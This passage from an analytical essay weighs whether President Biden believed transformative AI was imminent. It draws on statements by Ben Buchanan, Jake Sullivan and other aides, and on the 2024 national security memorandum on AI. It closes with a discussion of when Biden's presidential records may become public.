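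Klein made the most specific forecast in the episode, telling Buchanan that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was "landing in a two- to three-year time frame". Buchanan asked for "an intellectual humility" and said that someone could reasonably expect the technology "pretty soon" without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. Marcus, who thought there was almost no chance of AGI in two to three years, took this as doubt about the timing and welcomed it. Klein then emailed Marcus to suggest that Buchanan was mainly unsure what the government should do, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right. Klein's reading fits Buchanan's words better, so Buchanan held the short-timeline view or something very close to it.

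Marcus praised the episode for its inside knowledge of the Biden administration's thinking, but he quoted nothing from Buchanan about what Biden himself expected. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview he recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that Sullivan, the deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed "and ultimately the President gave us top cover at every turn". He meant that Biden backed and protected the group's work, though Biden may not have shared its reasons.

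In the same interview, Buchanan described a policy that a president could have backed without sharing his expectations for AI. Between 2018 and 2020, he had come to believe that AI would keep improving as companies used more computing power. When he arrived at the White House, he and a few colleagues pushed for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which the administration imposed in October 2022. But those limits "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", he said, and officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

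Buchanan also said he had once imagined that someone, "maybe the president", simply makes a decision and it happens, but he found that there was much more process. His group had to persuade Sullivan and other senior staff while most of the government was thinking about COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine, and then the policy had to get through the agencies. The arguments that survive this process tend to be the ones the most people can accept. By the time a proposal reached Biden, it may no longer have included the forecast that inspired it.

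### Sullivan's speech and the memorandum

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, a directive to defense, intelligence and foreign policy agencies. He left the announcement to Sullivan, his national security adviser, who spoke that day at the National Defense University in Washington. Biden made none of his own main statements on AI between his United Nations address that September and his final week in office in January 2025.

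Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, said three things set AI apart from earlier technologies. Two were about timing, and the other was that private companies were leading its development.

Sullivan began with the speed of AI development. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes spending years on one. By 2022 Google DeepMind had released AI predictions for hundreds of millions. Sullivan said an AI application his audience was working on could look fundamentally different "six weeks from now".

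Sullivan said that over four years he had asked scientists, company heads, engineers and activists what to expect next, and their answers had little in common. Some thought that AI's abilities would keep growing exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had stalled or soon would, and that the important work would be putting existing AI to use. Sullivan called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and, without choosing between these views, said the government had to be ready for every possibility "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond".

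Biden had stressed the same uncertainty at the United Nations a month earlier, in a line that may well have come from the staff of Sullivan, his national security adviser. If so, it sounds more like Sullivan's own view than diplomatic modesty.

Sullivan also quoted Biden's comparison with the last 50 years and added, "He's right." But he gave the coming period as 10 years, although Biden had just said "2 to 10 years" in New York. If Sullivan's office had given Biden the shorter figure as a serious forecast, Sullivan would probably have used it too. He also doesn't seem to have thought of the comparison as a forecast about AI. He used it to introduce a passage on working with other countries, though it would have been much more useful earlier, when he was explaining how fast AI might advance.

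Buchanan has said that he and his colleagues worked on the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum says that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It lists these as better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data. It therefore concludes that AI of the current kind "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", and says that one shared system is expected to replace many of the separate tools that agencies used for particular jobs.

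This is a cautious version of Buchanan's argument. The drafters took the trend seriously enough to reorganize agencies around it, but no policy section mentions AGI or gives a date for any capability.

The instructions on testing are bolder. Within 180 days, the government's AI Safety Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The testers would check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other dangerous models. AI that builds better AI is central to most scenarios in which AGI arrives suddenly, so whoever wrote the line about automated development had at least considered such scenarios. Another instruction called for ways to measure AI's ability in science, mathematics, coding and "general reasoning".

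Biden's signature shows that he approved of all this as policy, but it doesn't show that he thought the dangers were likely. The 2023 executive order, which called for the memorandum, covered some of the same dangers, and he didn't mention them in his speech about the order.

The memorandum also required reports to the president, and Biden could have learned a lot from them about where AI was heading. The AI Safety Institute had to summarize its test findings, the Energy Department had to assess nuclear risks, and the heads of seven agencies and missions had to account for their work. But the first of these reports were due on July 21, 2025, 270 days after the signing and six months after Biden left office, so they would go to his successor.

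### Sullivan's later warnings

Sullivan spoke more dramatically as he prepared to leave. On January 13, 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest national security threat facing the next administration. He said he could easily have answered China or Russia, but chose "the scale, pace, and breathtaking speed with which AI is going to transform" the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025).

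That same day, in his State Department speech, Biden named climate change, not AI, as the greatest threat to humanity. Sullivan was talking about national security, so the two men didn't quite contradict each other. Still, it's hard to believe that Biden had absorbed Sullivan's view of AI and thought it the most important thing to pass on.

Five days later, with three days left in his job, Sullivan phoned the news site Axios with what it called a "catastrophic" warning. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) summarized his view that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Many of the article's most striking phrases, including one about "God-like powers", are the reporters' words, not quotations from Sullivan. He did say that failure could bring "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" within many people's reach, "massive disruption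 and dislocation of jobs" and an "avalanche of misinformation". He also said, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

Sullivan's warning about jobs was much stronger than anything Biden had said about AI and work, including in the farewell address three days before. But not all of these dangers require AGI, and "the next few years" was a deadline for government to get its policy right. Sullivan explained his expectations more clearly in the summer of 2025, in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that powerful, transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility", and that he had treated it as one while in office. Asked in effect whether he was a believer, he said he didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed.

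Sullivan planned for the possibility of short timelines without assuming they were right. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, and called people to ask how plausible it was. Some said it was entirely credible, others less so. He found such ideas hard to think about and preferred to focus on concrete problems such as cyberattacks and lost jobs, though he insisted he took the larger dangers seriously.

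Sullivan also didn't want the training of future AI models "offshored and outsourced", because America had made that mistake with earlier industries. Biden had made nearly the same argument in January, when he compared AI to computer chips, and Sullivan's staff may have supplied it. Sullivan used the argument while thinking AGI might be two years away, so Biden's use of it is only weak evidence that he saw AI as an ordinary industry.

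Sullivan has kept to this position. In a January article, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he again described a range of opinion, from people who think adopting AI will take decades to people who expect a "superintelligence explosion" within a few years. In a February interview, PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), he discussed eight scenarios for competition with China that he had written with a former colleague. In the first scenario, superintelligence arrives shortly, and he said many people, including heads of major AI companies, believed the world was in that scenario.

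In the same interview, Sullivan said that he and his Chinese counterpart had "teed up" the proposal for talks on AI risk, and that the later statement on nuclear weapons took nearly a year to negotiate. Biden endorsed both of these AI agreements with Xi Jinping, but Sullivan's account makes them sound like the work of advisers.

### What aides said of Biden

Several aides have described how Biden reacted to AI in private. Most of their stories date from 2023 and are mainly about things he saw for himself.

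The earliest account is about the demonstration of ChatGPT that spring. In Diamond's version, an aide typed the prompts. Quartz, relaying an interview that the science adviser Arati Prabhakar gave to Wired, made it sound more like a game between her and Biden. The two of them asked the chatbot to explain the New Jersey case to a first grader, and its answer began "OK, kiddo". They then had it write a legal brief for the Supreme Court, the kind of work Biden once did for a living as a lawyer. Nobody has reported that he drew any broad conclusions about desk jobs from the demonstration.

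Prabhakar may have influenced Biden's expectations more than Buchanan did. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023) named her as one of the experts he turned to with questions about AI. In September 2023, she told a House subcommittee that AI was "a top priority for President Biden" (*Testimony of Arati Prabhakar*, 2023). Knowing what she told him about AGI, if he asked, would be at least as useful as knowing Buchanan's opinion.

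The fullest account is Boak and O'Brien's report of October 30, 2023, the day Biden signed the executive order on AI. They reported that he had been "profoundly curious" about AI during the months of meetings that led to the order. His science council focused on AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. On the Thursday before the signing, he met aides in the Oval Office to finish the order. The meeting ran 70 minutes instead of the scheduled 30, in a week when he was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas, and the choice of a new House speaker.

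Reed said Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone." Biden had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, read some bad AI poetry and heard cloned voices. The reporters wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to make labeling a priority. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist also explained to him how AI might help account for the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme weather.

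One weekend at Camp David, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*. The villain is a sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

This story is the only one of these accounts that connects Biden with AI that acts against people on its own. He had talked about machines that think for themselves at a press conference in June 2023, the month before the film opened, so the film didn't give him the idea. The story also doesn't show when he expected such AI to arrive, since a film can frighten people who don't expect to face the danger it shows.

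Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and that they had to go as fast as the technology, or faster. So Biden thought AI was moving quickly, but the lesson he drew from social media is enough to explain his hurry.

Reed and Zients were promoting an order that Biden was about to sign, so they had good reason to portray him as alert, curious and in charge. They also chose stories that newspaper readers would enjoy, such as one about the president's dog, over a discussion of how computing power affects AI progress, so the lack of any mention of AGI proves little. The length of the Oval Office meeting is harder to dismiss, because it shows that Biden cared about the subject even when he had pressing reasons to end the meeting.

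### Three explanations

Biden may have shared his aides' view about timing but kept it out of his speeches. If so, his private papers should contain questions about when AGI would arrive, or orders to prepare for it, and aides should eventually remember him talking about it.

What the administration said publicly certainly differed from what it said privately. Axios reported that Biden's "high command" had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but always came back to China in background conversations and basically said that nothing mattered except beating China in AI. If officials were that guarded about China, they could have been guarded about AGI too. But Axios was describing Biden's senior staff, not Biden, and they could have wanted to beat China whatever timeline they expected.

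The strongest evidence against this explanation is that Buchanan seems not to have said Biden was convinced that transformative AI might come soon. According to Understanding AI, Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and others of the same thing, and it would have helped to say that the president he served believed it. Perhaps he was respecting a confidence, or thought that an unpopular former president's view would persuade few people. But when he had the chance in late 2025, he credited Biden only with support.

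Biden may have heard the forecasts and remained uncommitted. If so, we would expect him to talk about speed and uncertainty together, and to approve policies that made sense whether or not AGI came soon. The public evidence fits both expectations well. We would also expect his briefing papers to set out a range of opinion, much as Sullivan did at the National Defense University, but nobody outside government has seen them.

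It is also the most natural result of how the White House worked. Sullivan, the president's main adviser on national security, thought the experts' disagreement was real, so he would more likely have given Biden the whole range of views than only Buchanan's end of it. But this explanation fits almost anything Biden might have said, since an uncommitted president could say something alarming one day and something reassuring the next.

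The forecasts may hardly have reached Biden. If so, his aides' stories should be about fake pictures, poems and films, as they are, and the papers that reached his desk should deal mostly with the practical effects of AI. He might have heard about AGI only in passing, as one worry among dozens.

Biden's unprompted remarks in June 2023 about machines that think for themselves show that he had heard, and remembered, some scientists' fear of losing control of AI. But there is no sign that he had heard when this might happen, and he could have known about the fear without knowing that some of those scientists expected to lose control within five years. Sullivan's summary of the experts' disagreement may never have reached him.

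What Biden's aides have said best fits a president who had not settled on a view about AI timing. It fits almost as well with a president who knew that people feared AI but did not know the dates they predicted. The least likely possibility is that he believed the predictions but kept that to himself. One credible witness could change this ranking.

### When the papers open

Biden's papers could settle the question, but most will stay closed for years. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, they belong to the government, and the National Archives took charge of them when he left office. The public can start requesting them on January 20, 2030, five years after his term ended.

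A departing president can hold back six kinds of record for up to 12 years, in Biden's case until January 20, 2037. One kind is confidential advice between the president and his advisers, or among the advisers, which covers most of what anyone studying this question would want to read. Properly classified papers can stay secret for longer, and former and sitting presidents can try to block a release by claiming executive privilege. Congress, the courts and the sitting president can get access sooner for official purposes.

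These records would be the most useful:

- **Speech drafts.** They might show whether anyone wrote a forecast of AGI into the 2024 United Nations speech or the farewell address, and who took it out. They might also show who came up with "2 to 10 years".
- **Memos to the president.** Advisers would normally have sent Biden a paper explaining the 2023 order and another explaining the 2024 memorandum. Any notes he wrote in the margins would be better evidence than his signature.
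- **Notes of meetings.** The best candidates are the 70-minute session in the Oval Office and his private talk with the science council in April 2023.
- **His official diary.** It could identify the eight scientists he mentioned to the Air Force cadets, and say when he met them.
- **Intelligence briefings on AI.** These would show what he heard about China's progress and how soon analysts expected much stronger systems. They will probably be the last to open.

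The eight scientists could answer part of the question much sooner, because the records law doesn't bar them from saying publicly whether they gave Biden a date.
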